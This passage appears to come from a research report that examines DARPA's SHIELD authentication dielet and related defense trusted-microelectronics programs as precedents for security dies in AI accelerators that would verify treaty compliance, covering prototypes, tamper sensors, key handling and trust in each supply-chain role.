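# Defense trusted-microelectronics programs as precedents for security dies inside chip packages

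## What a security die is and what a treaty would ask of it

A security die is a small, separate piece of silicon that a manufacturer puts inside another chip's package to identify that chip, monitor it or limit what it can do. Much of the work on the idea comes from the US Department of Defense, which needs advanced chips but buys too few of them to influence the market. Factories have also moved abroad. *DoD Microelectronics*, by Shenoy, Crum and colleagues, puts the US share of chip production at about 37% in 1990 and nearly 12% at the time of writing. Since the 2000s the department has funded several ways of using chips from suppliers it does not fully trust. One program, SHIELD, put a microscopic authentication die inside the package. Another, SHIP, had companies combine dies from different sources in one package.

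More recently, researchers have proposed security hardware for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, so that states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The defense programs are an obvious precedent, but they served a single buyer, while a treaty has at least two parties who suspect each other. How much of the programs' experience applies to a treaty depends on what the die has to do and who handles it before it goes into service.

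### From design to installation

Every chip starts as a die, a single piece of silicon carrying a circuit, and ends up in a package, which protects the die and connects it to a circuit board. The OECD's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Panama* splits production into design, wafer fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging.

Designers create the circuit with specialized software and usually license some ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and memory interfaces, from other companies. A mask maker turns the finished design into patterned plates, which the factory uses to build many copies of the circuit, layer by layer, on a wafer of silicon. Testers then touch fine probes to the dies while they are still on the wafer. This step, called wafer probe, is also a convenient time to write data into a die, and the SHIELD team used it to load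 secret keys. An assembly company cuts the wafer, packages the dies and tests them again. The packaged chips then pass through distributors and board makers to the builder of the final equipment. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) traced the path of one component of the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft, which changed hands 15 times before final installation.

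Some companies, such as Intel, can do everything from design to packaging. NVIDIA designs its accelerators and contracts out the rest. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of memory, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package the final products. Most of this supply chain is in Asia. Governments can also handle the chips. A US license of February 2026 for small shipments of NVIDIA's H200 accelerator to specific Chinese customers requires an inspection in the United States before the chips leave.

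Each handover creates an opportunity for abuse. Bernstein and colleagues list insiders and compromised software tools at the design stage, factories that make more dies than the customer ordered, dies that fail testing but reach the market anyway, and false test results. In their usage, a counterfeit is a part that the original manufacturer made but that someone passes off as new and sound, such as a used chip with fresh markings. A clone is a copy made elsewhere, possibly with altered function. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuit during design or manufacture, and it can be present in a genuine part with correct paperwork. Checking a chip's identity therefore helps against counterfeits and clones but not against a Trojan in a genuine part.

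### Several dies in one package

A multi-chip package holds several dies and the connections between them. A chiplet is a die with one main function, designed to be combined with others in such a package. Chiplets appeal to the Pentagon partly because they give it more freedom in choosing suppliers. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the dies can come from any foundry, meaning a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Combining dies from different designers, factories or processes is called heterogeneous integration.

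The dies often sit side by side on an interposer, a layer that carries the wiring between them. Some researchers have proposed active interposers, which also contain transistors. For security purposes, an active interposer is another chip with its own designer and factory, so it adds another place for a Trojan. Manufacturers can also stack dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon.

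NVIDIA already packages its accelerators this way, using TSMC's CoWoS method, which places several dies on a silicon interposer and suits pairing a processor with memory. A security die would thus be one more component on an assembly line that already joins dies from different companies. Few such lines are American. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) puts the US share of the advanced packaging market at 3%.

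### Four jobs

The least demanding job is to identify the package, and the usual method is challenge-response. Suppose the die holds a secret key K. A verifier sends a random number c, the challenge. The die combines the two and returns

r = f(K, c),

where f is a cryptographic function whose output nobody can practically predict without K. The verifier then checks r. Since c is new every time, an attacker who has recorded earlier answers cannot reuse them.

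*Challenge-Response Protocol*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes two versions of the check. In one, the verifier has a copy of K and repeats the calculation. In the other, the die uses a private key and the verifier needs only the matching public key. The choice is mostly an engineering one between friends, but it matters a good deal between rivals, because anyone who holds the verifier's copy of a shared key can impersonate the die by answering challenges.

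A correct answer proves only that the responder has the key, not that it is still beside the right host die (the die that does the package's main work). Engineers call assurance of the latter "binding". The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the proceedings of a workshop, similarly cautions that SHIELD's tags will work "as long as they are affixed to legitimate hardware".

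A security die can also record tampering. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, a web page from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran SHIELD, describes unpowered sensors that register attempts to open the package, unsolder the chip or take an image of it. *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD* explains that the record stays in the die until someone reads it during a later authentication. An inspector therefore learns of an attack only at the next reading, which may be months later.

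A security die can provide identification and tamper records without a wire to the host die. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, describes a die that takes its power by radio from the reader. This independence is convenient, but it also means the die cannot report what the host is computing.

A security die needs connections to the host processor to monitor it. Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues (2010), in *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration*, proposed stacking a security die on an ordinary processor. They call a monitor passive if it only reads the processor's signals, for example to log every access to a region of memory. An active monitor can also disable, reroute or override the signals, and so restrict the host. For an AI accelerator, monitoring might mean counting operations, and restriction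 might mean halting a chip that had exceeded an agreed limit on training. In Valamehr and colleagues' scheme, every processor is built with connection points for the extra die, so a die that monitors or restricts a chip needs help from that chip's designer.

Whatever its job, the security die acts as a root of trust, the component whose correct behavior the other security checks assume. One definition in NIST's *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The rest of the device cannot independently check the die, so any reason to trust it has to come from outside the device, from knowing who made it and what has happened to it since.

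### Whose honesty may matter

Five roles recur. One company may fill several of them, which leaves fewer parties to trust but also fewer to check each other.

- The designer decides what the security die does, and could add a hidden way to read the key or a command that switches off the sensors. Where the die monitors or restricts, the host's designer matters as well, since that designer chooses which signals it can reach.
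- The die factory could build a Trojan into the circuit. It could also run off extra dies and sell them or keep them.
- The key loader writes a secret into each die and sends a record to the database. A leaked copy is enough for a convincing fake, even if the silicon itself is perfect.
- The assembler brings the security die and the host die together, so binding rests on the assembler's work. A dishonest one could put a genuine security die next to the wrong host.
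- The operator of the reader and database issues the challenges and announces the result. Nothing in the cryptography stops an operator from announcing a pass for a fake or a failure for a genuine part. With shared keys, the database also holds everything an impostor needs.

A participant at the National Academies workshop would have added test equipment, and wanted any formal assessment of components to consider how far the buyer can trust that equipment over the life of a system.

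Even if the people in all five roles are honest, the result may not be sound. *Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration*, by Huffmire, Levin and colleagues, starts from an old rule of computer security that a component deserves no more trust than the components it depends on. If the security die gets its electricity through the host die, a malicious host can cut the supply. If its messages leave the package through the host, the host can block them, and it can also read or change them unless cryptography protects them.

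### The treaty problem

In the defense programs, the buyer and the verifier were on the same side, because the Department of Defense wanted to know whether its own chips were genuine. Under a treaty, the verifier and the owner of the chips would be different states. Suppose State A wants to verify how State B uses its AI accelerators. B holds the chips and, if it means to cheat, has years and perhaps a national laboratory in which to work on them, so A needs to know that the security die would still give true readings. If A's engineers made the die, B has to worry that it might leak B's models and data or contain a switch that shuts down B's data centers in a crisis. If B made the die, A has to worry about its design. Both states must trust the same device, whichever of them made it or holds it. Ordinary inspection can't easily replace the die, because inspectors in an AI data center would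 find no physical traces that separate permitted from prohibited computation, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes. Proposals such as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would therefore add a rule-checking processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists designing and verifying such a processor among the likely key difficulties.

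### Kinds of evidence

The defense programs differ in the evidence they offer, and it is easy to credit one of them with something that only another tested.

SHIELD led to working prototypes. Bernstein and colleagues report that a complete authentication takes one to two seconds, including internet delay. A prototype shows whether the device can be built and works when everyone cooperates, but not how well it would resist an attacker with money and time. There is some reason for caution, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites multiple cases in which individual researchers on low budgets got around the hardware security of leading companies.

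SHIP's two contractors, Intel and the radio-chip maker Qorvo, have delivered first prototypes, according to Shenoy and colleagues. These deliveries are good evidence that a commercial line can join dies from different sources for a military customer. They are weak evidence that no die has been tampered with, because a package with a well-hidden Trojan in one of its dies could pass the same functional tests.

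Much of the evidence for dies that monitor or restrict a processor comes from simulation and design analysis. Valamehr and colleagues simulated their circuits, then estimated the loss of speed by running standard benchmark programs on a simulated processor. Such work can show that a mechanism is coherent and roughly how much it would slow the processor. It cannot reveal manufacturing faults, and its results hold only under its assumptions. Huffmire and colleagues concluded that a security die can definitely provide useful services while joined to an untrustworthy processor. However, they had first excluded hardware Trojans and physical probing of the security die, both of which a treaty inspector would have to consider.

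Controlled tests, unlike the other kinds of evidence, measure how often examiners detect modified chips and how often they raise false alarms. The organizers know which chips carry a modification, and the examiners look for it. The resulting rates apply only to the modifications the organizers thought of, on the chips they picked, and a state planning to cheat would try to design something outside that set. Examiners may also need help that a rival would not give. A Navy speaker told the National Academies workshop that physical examination is slow and expensive, in part because it requires knowledge of the intended design and known-good specimens for comparison.

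Procurement history covers the longest period but reveals the least about any individual chip. It shows which suppliers the Department of Defense accepted and under what rules. For example, a 2012 instruction requires that accredited suppliers design, make and package any custom chips that acquisition programs use. One participant at the workshop noted that this sort of government policy did not cover commercial off-the-shelf parts, which made up most of the microelectronics in mission-critical systems. Procurement records show what a cautious buyer was willing to accept for years, but they cannot establish that the accepted chips were free of Trojans, because the records would look the same if a Trojan had gone undetected.

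## Hardware prototypes of the SHIELD authentication die

DARPA started SHIELD because used and fake chips kept entering military equipment as new, genuine parts. DARPA's program announcement, *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), cites a Senate inquiry's figure of more than one million suspect parts linked to known supply-chain compromises in two years.

DARPA wanted a die small and cheap enough to go into almost any chip package. The die, which it called a dielet, was to measure 100 by 100 micrometers, contain a full encryption engine and tamper sensors, and cost less than a penny. It would have no electrical connection to the host chip, so the host's design could stay the same. The sensors had to work without power, because chips in storage have none. DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) puts the power budget at under 50 microwatts and the circuit at up to 100,000 transistors.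 For comparison, Intel's 8088 processor of 1979 had 29,000 transistors, and its 286 of 1982 had 134,000 (Leef, *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef*, 2021).

Three contractors did the main work. IndustryTap, a news site, reports awards of $12.3 million to the defense company Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to the research institute SRI International and $4.1 million to the engineering laboratory Draper. Northrop Grumman and SRI each built a dielet, while Draper worked on tamper sensors and on ways to make a dielet break when someone removes it.

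In its announcement, DARPA promised "100 percent assurance" against used parts sold as new, unlicensed extra production, test rejects, false grades or dates, clones, and covert repackaging. This was an aim that no single feature of the dielet could achieve. The cryptographic check detects clones because they have no valid key. It also detects chips that a factory makes beyond the order, provided the factory cannot obtain spare dielets. A false date or grade would conflict with the server's record for that part.

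Used chips are harder to catch because they still contain their genuine dielets and would pass the key check. To detect them, the system needs either a sensor that has registered the heat of unsoldering or a suspicious history of earlier checks. *A Perspective on Security and Trust Requirements for the Future* (Plaks, 2019) notes that the server stores the date, time and place of each check. DARPA made the dielet fragile to keep people from moving a genuine one to a different chip. DARPA had two other programs, TRUST and IRIS, for Trojans and other threats at the design and manufacturing stages.

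### One authentication, step by step

The 2014 announcement sets out the procedure, and SRI's prototype followed the same pattern:

1. An operator holds a probe close to the package. The probe's radio field powers the dielet, which has no battery.
2. The dielet transmits its serial number, and a phone or tablet passes the number to a central server.
3. The server sends back a challenge, unencrypted.
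4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key. It returns the result along with the readings of its tamper sensors.
5. The server, which has a copy of the key, checks the result and the readings, and the operator's screen shows a pass or a failure.

The dielet does little more than one encryption, so it can run on microwatts. The phone needs no secrets, so an untrained person could carry out the check anywhere with an internet connection. In SRI's version, an Android device controlled the reader and communicated over an encrypted connection with a server on Amazon's commercial cloud, which also stored the keys.

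SRI's figure of one to two seconds covers the whole exchange. A rough calculation suggests that the radio link accounts for little of it.

This calculation of time on the radio link assumes a 128-bit challenge, because AES, the encryption standard that DARPA specified, works on blocks of that length. It uses two example link speeds, 6.25 and 125 kilobits per second.

- At 6.25 kbit/s: 128 ÷ 6,250 = 0.020 seconds.
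- At 125 kbit/s: 128 ÷ 125,000 = 0.001 seconds.

A 64-bit serial number, a 128-bit challenge and a 128-bit answer total 320 bits, which would take about 0.05 seconds to send even at the slower speed. Sensor readings and error checks would add some time. But if SRI's link ran anywhere in this range, the network, the server and the reader's electronics took up most of the one to two seconds, so a faster dielet would hardly have shortened the check.

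A quick and correct answer also depends on a sound protocol, and the first one DARPA published, an example in its call for proposals, had a flaw. *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD* presents an attack on it that would have defeated the program's main goal of detecting and tracing tampering. The paper also offers a repair that needs only 64 bits of extra memory, an 8-bit counter, a small random-number generator and some control logic. A team has to know it needs the repair before the design goes to the factory.

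### The two prototypes

SRI had its dielet made in TSMC's 28-nanometer process. (Lower numbers denote manufacturing generations with smaller transistors.) *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, describes two antennas on the die itself. An ordinary radio tag uses a separate, much larger antenna that would be awkward to fit inside a chip package. A tiny antenna limits range, because the voltage that a radio field induces in a loop of wire increases with the loop's area and the field's frequency. A loop this small therefore needs a high frequency, a very close reader, or both.

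To demonstrate the dielet, SRI used a 228-lead Kyocera package with a small recess to hold the die. The host was a Xilinx FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. Kane and colleagues' poster shows the finished package, the signal the reader picked up and a phone screen reporting a pass. This is good evidence that the whole chain, from the dielet's radio to the server, worked at least once. But neither the poster nor SRI's 2018 talk gives the number of dielets tried or the share that responded, so the one to two seconds is the time for a successful check, and the failure rate can't be determined from these sources.

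Northrop Grumman chose a newer 14-nanometer process. An abstract by its engineer Chorosinski gives the dielet's thickness as 20 micrometers, compared with 30 for SRI's. The memory for the dielet's ID and encryption key came from a specialist supplier, Kilopass. It held 320 bits, exactly what SRI's 64-bit ID and 256-bit key would need, and was one-time-programmable, so nobody could rewrite it once it was set (Kilopass, 2017). Reading the memory took 10 microwatts, a fifth of the dielet's power budget, and Kilopass had to develop a new memory array to get the power that low.

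Northrop Grumman's design also had a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives an identifier from random manufacturing variation in its silicon. AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, an interview with Serge Leef, who managed SHIELD in its later years, describes how the manufacturer would query each dielet's PUF at the start of its life and register the result with the server.

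| | SRI | Northrop Grumman |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC, 28 nm | 14 nm |
| Size | 100 × 100 × 30 µm | 100 × 100 × 20 µm |
| Identity and key | 64-bit ID and 256-bit key, written at wafer probe | PUF, plus 320 bits of one-time-programmable memory for ID and key |
| Radio link | Two antennas on the die | Antenna on the die, near-field high-frequency (HF) link (2016 plan) |
| Tamper sensing | SRI's poster mentions no sensor | Temperature-history sensor from Sandia |
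| Place in the package | Well in a Kyocera package with a Xilinx FPGA | Marked position in the host's package (2016 plan) |
| Published performance figure | 1–2 seconds for a complete check | 10 µW to read the memory (supplier's figure) |

Plaks reports, on a slide that credits SHIELD, that the first silicon version of a Defense Department PUF failed. Its output voltages should have been spread evenly, but most were too close to zero. The circuit's physical layout caused the problem, because the behavior of transistors this small depends strongly on what lies next to them on the die. Layout effects are much the same in every copy, so they reduce the randomness that a PUF needs, and identifiers from different dies could be too similar to tell the dies apart. The designers' models presumably had not predicted the effect, which is a reason to give more weight to manufactured prototypes than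 to designs on paper.

### Sensors that remember heat and X-rays

Draper published the most detailed measurements. Freifeld and Chaparala's *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies* describes a sensor based on a floating gate, a small conductor surrounded by insulation. The gate is charged before the dielet goes into service. Heat or radiation gives some of the charge enough energy to leak away, which lowers the voltage measured later. At ordinary temperatures the loss levels off, so years on a shelf alone should not make a chip look suspicious.

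For the heat test, Draper put sensors through a reflow oven, which melts solder to attach chips to a circuit board. Each pass kept the sensors above 200 °C for about 90 seconds, and the engineers plotted the remaining voltage against the number of passes, up to five. The number of passes matters because a genuine chip may also go through such an oven when a manufacturer solders it to its first board. A chip that a counterfeiter has unsoldered and resold would have been through more heat than its documented history accounts for.

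The X-ray test used a 50-kilovolt source 3 centimeters from the sensor. A dose of 700 rad (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) moved the voltage about as far as one pass through the oven. Freifeld and Chaparala put the dose for a typical three-dimensional X-ray image of a chip at around 20,000 rad, nearly 30 times as much. They conclude that the sensor would certainly detect an attempt to reverse-engineer the host chip by X-ray.

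The word "certainly" seems too strong. A 0.25 mm lid of Kovar, a metal alloy common in chip packages, would have blocked all the X-rays in this test. The poster reports no attempt to take an image while limiting the sensor's dose. The reading is also ambiguous, because a small dose of X-rays leaves nearly the same voltage as one extra pass through the oven. Draper could adjust the sensitivity by changing the metal layers above the gate, so two sensors with different sensitivities might distinguish the two causes, but the poster does not report testing this.

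Sandia, a US national laboratory, took a different approach for Northrop Grumman. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) describes Sandia's sensor as a thin film whose electrical resistance would change after exposure to at least 220 °C. The reader would detect the change at the next check and might be able to determine how many times it had happened. The article covers work in progress and gives no measurements.

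DARPA had also suggested sensing light, which would reveal that someone had opened the package. Draper's poster says only that engineers could adapt the floating gate for light. The published results therefore cover heat and X-rays, two of the several kinds of attack the program set out to detect.

### Dies that break on removal

A sensor is of little use if a counterfeiter can remove the dielet intact and place it beside another chip. Draper tried to prevent this by etching patterns into the back of the die, beneath the working circuit. On a test wafer 10 micrometers thick, the pattern was 7 micrometers deep, leaving 3 micrometers of silicon in places. Prying such a die loose should crack it or bend it enough to change how the circuit behaves.

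The same die has to survive its own installation, the assembly of the host package and years of normal use. Draper made and tested many versions to check its computer models of where the silicon would break. Counterintuitively, some of the patterns made the dies stronger. Draper's test wafer was half as thick as Northrop Grumman's prototype dielet and a third as thick as SRI's. The technique is promising, but the poster doesn't give the figure a buyer would most want, which is how often a dielet breaks when someone tries to remove it from a finished package.

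### Cutting, handling and inserting the dies

The small size of the dielet makes it cheap, because one wafer yields millions of them.

The number of dielets per wafer is at most the wafer's area divided by the area of one dielet. A wafer 300 millimeters across has an area of π × 150² ≈ 70,700 mm², and a dielet covers 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 mm².

- By area alone: 70,700 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 7.1 million dielets.
- With cutting lanes 30 micrometers wide, each dielet takes up 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.0169 mm², and 70,700 ÷ 0.0169 ≈ 4.2 million dielets.

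Both results ignore partial dies at the edge of the wafer and dies that fail testing. RFID Journal reports 3.5 million dielets per wafer for Northrop Grumman's design, which would correspond to lanes of about 42 micrometers if nothing were lost at the edge. Cutting 30-micrometer lanes uses up about 41% of the wafer for dielets, but would use up less than 1% for chips 10 millimeters on a side.

Once cut, the dielets are hard to handle. A dielet 30 micrometers thick weighs about 0.7 millionths of a gram, calculated from the density of silicon, so static electricity or a trace of moisture can hold it more firmly than gravity does. A machine has to pick it up, keep it the right way round, and put it where a reader can find it. In September 2015 the program had only dummy dielets, which researchers had made to practice dicing, sorting, picking and placing. Northrop Grumman gave the handling problem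 to the Georgia Tech Packaging Research Center. Georgia Tech's solution was to encapsulate the dielets in protective material, which makes them larger, sturdier and easier for equipment to grip.

The team then needed a way to get the dielet into a product. Mounting it in a well, as SRI did, worked in the demonstration, but this requires a package with a recess of the right size, which has to be ordered in advance. Bernstein and colleagues mention the simpler option of gluing the dielet to the outside of a finished package with epoxy. This would suit parts that a buyer already owns and trusts. It also leaves the dielet exposed, which makes its built-in fragility more important.

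SRI's proposed business model kept dielet insertion in one place. A chip manufacturer would ship its finished products to a SHIELD facility, which would install the dielets and send the products back or on to a distributor. The manufacturer would not have to learn to handle dust-sized dies, but the chips would make an extra trip and pass through another company, adding the kind of handover whose risks SHIELD was meant to address.

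Bernstein and colleagues also suggest places much earlier in production. Each protects a different object:

- A dielet attached to a blank wafer would let a factory check the wafer's identity as it moved from one process step to the next.
- One in the cutting lanes between chips would help protect the design during manufacturing, but the saw would remove it when the wafer was cut.
- A dielet attached to the frame or glass of a mask would identify the mask at each transfer.
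- Designers could also copy the dielet's circuit into unused space on the host die itself, for example on a spare connection pad. There would then be no separate die to insert, and the same factory would make both circuits.

These were proposals on a slide, and SRI's demonstration covered only insertion in a package.

### How firm the one-cent price was

DARPA wanted dielets in inexpensive parts as well as costly ones, so the dielets themselves had to be cheap. Leef said existing security devices started at 25 cents apiece. In January 2019 he told Route Fifty (*Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?*) that the project was aiming for one cent per dielet. Later that year, in the AFCEA interview, he said SHIELD "costs less than one penny".

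Neither article cites a production run or a factory quotation to justify stating the target price as a fact. The arithmetic does not rule out the price. At one cent each, the 3.5 million dielets on a wafer would bring in $35,000, which has to cover the wafer, testing, key loading, cutting and sorting. Testing alone could be difficult. At one second per dielet, a single wafer would take about 40 days, so the factory would have to test many dielets at once or finish each in a few thousandths of a second. Northrop Grumman planned to deliver 1,000 dielets for insertion, less than a thousandth of a wafer, which is too few to show much about the cost of mass production.

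SHIELD's one-cent figure also covers only the dielet, not the special package, the labor of insertion, the readers or the server. These extra costs would matter a good deal for a cheap part but very little for an expensive processor, whose buyer could afford a security die at many times SHIELD's price.

### Readiness and later use

According to the AFCEA interview, DARPA and its contractors had demonstrated the concept and reached technology readiness level 6, a rating that came from DARPA, which funded the work. On a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in actual operation), level 6 means that a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, which is well short of a product.

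Scott Suko, an engineer at Northrop Grumman, told RFID Journal in 2016 that the last phase would include real scenarios in which the team deliberately inserted counterfeit parts to see how well SHIELD caught them. Such a trial would have produced a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and would have been better evidence of SHIELD's value than any number of successful checks on genuine parts. Leef mentioned neither rate in his later accounts. In January 2019, when the last phase should have ended, DARPA was still testing two prototype dielets.

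Leef was by then looking for organizations to take over the technology. He described three possibilities without naming them. A large defense contractor was considering dielets for tracking parts, and the managers of a major new weapons platform wanted to follow its supply chain from the beginning. Some semiconductor companies that already sold security products were discussing licenses. There was also a proposal for a follow-on project with the Army.

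There is no public confirmation that any of these led to regular use. DARPA's program page marks SHIELD as complete and names no adopter. Dielets could be in use anyway, since a weapons program might well keep such a measure secret. But there is no public record of their failure rates or of attempted attacks over years of service, so a treaty negotiator who wanted evidence of durability would have to look elsewhere.

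Several unrelated projects share the name SHIELD and can be mistaken for a revival of the authentication-die program. The Missile Defense Agency has a contract called SHIELD, and SHIELD USA is a chip-packaging project. DARPA has also reused the acronym for a biology program on preventive treatments that medics can give after an injury.

### DARPA's move to security inside the host chip

DARPA next planned to put the protection into the host chip through a four-year program, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), due to begin in the fall of 2019. Leef said he wanted security to become commonplace in chips. Few companies can afford specialists in chip security, so the program aimed to have design software add the defenses.

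The software would assemble a chip from ready-made blocks and include a security engine, a section of the chip that acts as its root of trust. Leef's 2021 slides show three versions of the engine, built around different processor designs. Their parts include a cryptographic unit, a PUF, a runtime monitor, and an "odometer". Unlike a SHIELD dielet, the engine shares the host's power and has internal connections to it, so it can do more than answer a radio query.

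More security usually means a larger or slower chip. In AISS the customer gives weights to performance, size, power and security, and the software searches for designs that score well on the combination. One of Leef's slides gives the example of a controller for a car's power doors and windows, with size weighted at 9, power and security at 3 each, and performance at 2. The customer can also weight four kinds of attack separately within security, and the example gives supply-chain attacks a 7 and malicious hardware a 1. The software needs a fast way to estimate how secure a candidate design is, which Leef's slides list as something researchers still had to develop. Security is harder to measure than size or speed because it depends on attacks that may not exist yet.

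Moving the security engine onto the host die, as in AISS, removes some of SHIELD's difficulties. There is no separate dielet to cut out, carry or glue, and a counterfeiter cannot move the engine to another chip. However, the engine comes from the same production line as its host, so a dishonest factory could alter both at once. SHIELD's dielet could come from a different designer and factory than the chip it authenticated. The AISS approach is sensible for a buyer who mainly fears counterfeiters in the distribution chain, but less attractive to one who distrusts the maker of the host.

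Leef also acknowledges in the slides that AISS covers only what engineers can build into the chip, although many effective attacks happen outside it. He writes that some off-chip support is still necessary. The tasks he places outside the chip include tracking the part and managing its keys, both of which SHIELD had assigned to its server.

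## Who had to be trusted in the SHIELD system

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who has held a part. In one slide, Bernstein and colleagues call this "unworkable" for today's global supply chains. With SHIELD, DARPA's alternative, a buyer can check a chip at the end of the supply chain, whoever handled it on the way. However, the check is reliable only if the dielet, its key and its host were handled properly beforehand, and several commercial companies were involved in that handling.

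### From dielet production to the field check

**Dielet production.** SRI designed its dielet and TSMC manufactured it. A dishonest engineer at either company could alter the circuit, for example to make it transmit its key on a secret command. Bernstein and colleagues describe no test for such a change. The design protects against overproduction because dielets leave the production line without keys. Extra dielets are useless until someone loads keys into them and registers them with the server.

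**Key programming.** At wafer probe, test equipment writes a different 256-bit key into each dielet. There are about 10^77 possible keys, so nobody will guess one, and a thief would do better to copy the keys at the tester. A key and a 64-bit ID take up 40 bytes, so a file covering the 4.2 million dielets that might fit on a wafer would be about 170 megabytes and fit easily on a memory stick. The slides don't specify whether TSMC, SRI or another company would run the tester. A dishonest operator could also load the same ID and key into two dielets. The server's record of times and places might expose the duplicates, but only if both were checked.

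A PUF, as in Northrop Grumman's design, can supply an identity that nobody has to write into the die. But someone has to take the first reading and could keep a copy. Commercial chipmakers face the same problem. *Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design* (Leef, 2022) describes enrollment as extracting a chip's unique ID into a secure server when the chip first receives power at wafer test.

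The server's operator controls enrollment, deciding which dielets count as genuine. To change the records, an outsider would have to get past the encrypted connection and Amazon's key storage, but an administrator could register a fake or delete a genuine entry. Bernstein and colleagues also list deactivating recalled products among the services a SHIELD business could sell. This is sensible, but it would let the operator make a sound part fail its check.

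In SRI's supply model, the chip manufacturer sends finished products to the SHIELD facility. If a thief swaps some of them for counterfeits on the way, the facility will install genuine dielets in the counterfeits. The dielet cannot prevent this because it isn't in the package yet, so this shipment needs the chain of custody that SHIELD was supposed to replace. The facility also has to guard its unused dielets, which already contain valid keys. A server could reject any dielet that has no record of installation, which would make a stolen batch less valuable.

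The installer puts the dielet in the package and reports which part it went into. Leef told AFCEA that a further exchange with the server then verifies that "this particular dielet was bound to this particular part". But the server's record of that pairing comes from the installer, so if the installer lied, every later check will give the same wrong answer.

During a field check, the server decides the result, so a hacked phone cannot make it accept a wrong answer. The phone can still display "pass" whatever the result, but an inspector can avoid this by bringing a trusted phone and reader.

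Someone who controls the reader could also relay the challenge to a genuine dielet elsewhere and send back its answer. A round trip to another continent usually takes a few tenths of a second, which would be hard to notice in a check that already takes one to two seconds. A buyer testing its own parts has no reason to do this, but a chip owner facing an outside inspector might.

### The shared-key problem

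In the procedure that DARPA (2014) published, the challenge travels unencrypted. This is harmless, since an eavesdropper who sees both the challenge and the answer still cannot work out the key. The server's copy of the key is a bigger risk. The server checks an answer by repeating the dielet's calculation with that key, so anyone who controls the database could imitate any dielet in it, using any transmitter that works with the reader.

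A key leak would also be hard to fix. Northrop Grumman's design stores the key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so the owner could not issue a new one. The only complete fix would be to replace the dielet in every affected chip, and DARPA had deliberately made dielets hard to remove.

A public-key design avoids the shared secret because the verifier needs only the die's public key, which can confirm the die's signature on a challenge but cannot create one. A table in Preneel's lecture *Entity authentication and key establishment* compares smart cards that use a shared secret with those that use public keys. Both resist guessing and eavesdropping, but only the public-key card also prevents the verifier from impersonating the card.

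A public-key design would still have required some trust in the people around the server:

| Event | Shared key (SHIELD) | Public key |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the verifier's database | Can imitate every dielet in it | Cannot imitate any die |
| An administrator adds a false entry | A fake passes | A fake passes |
| The key loader keeps copies | Can imitate those dielets | Can imitate those dies, unless each die generates its own key |
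| The factory builds in a way to extract keys | Can imitate the altered dielets | Can imitate the altered dies |

Public-key signatures would have been hard to fit within DARPA's limits on power and transistors for SHIELD, because signing takes far more arithmetic than one AES encryption. Storage would not have ruled them out, since a private key for elliptic-curve cryptography, a common public-key method, can be 256 bits long, the same as SRI's secret key. A typical signature at that key length has 512 bits and would take about 0.08 seconds to send at 6.25 kilobits per second, compared with 0.02 seconds for a 128-bit answer. A shared key was a reasonable choice for a one-cent part that only the Pentagon and its suppliers would check.

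As an intermediate option, the party with the key could calculate, say, 1,000 challenges and answers in advance and give the list to an inspector, who would use each pair once. The list would take up only 32 kilobytes, and a thief could not use it to answer any other challenge. But the inspector would have to trust the party with the key, which could build a perfect imitation.

### How a valid answer relates to the host chip

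If nobody has leaked or extracted the key, a correct answer comes from the genuine dielet. To conclude that the host chip is also genuine, the buyer has to accept three more things:

- The installer put this dielet in the package named in the record.
- The package contained the genuine host die at that time.
- Nobody has separated the dielet from the host die since.

Only the last of these depends on the dielet's physical design. The dielet's fragility deters a counterfeiter from moving it to another package, but not from leaving it in place and replacing the host die. In SRI's demonstration package, the dielet sat in its own well, so someone who opened the package carefully might be able to replace the Xilinx chip without touching the dielet.

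The sensors would then have to detect the attack. DARPA wanted them to detect the removal of a package's lid, but the published measurements cover only heat and X-rays. A heat sensor might not detect someone slowly grinding off the lid. The counterfeiter would also have to attach the new die's fine wires and close the package without leaving visible marks, so the attack would not necessarily be easy. But nobody has published a test of it, and a dielet that survives in place is not evidence that the die is original.

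Passing the dielet's authentication check gives no information about what the host die does. The dielet has no wired connection to the host, so it would return the same response if the host had burned out, contained a Trojan, or had no power.

### The claim about untrusted factories

Bernstein and colleagues make a stronger claim on one slide, that SHIELD "can ensure trusted components from an untrusted fab" (chip factory). On the same slide, they propose putting dielets on wafers, masks and packages, and recording the results of each chip's built-in self-tests on a blockchain, a ledger that several parties keep copies of so that none can change an old entry unnoticed.

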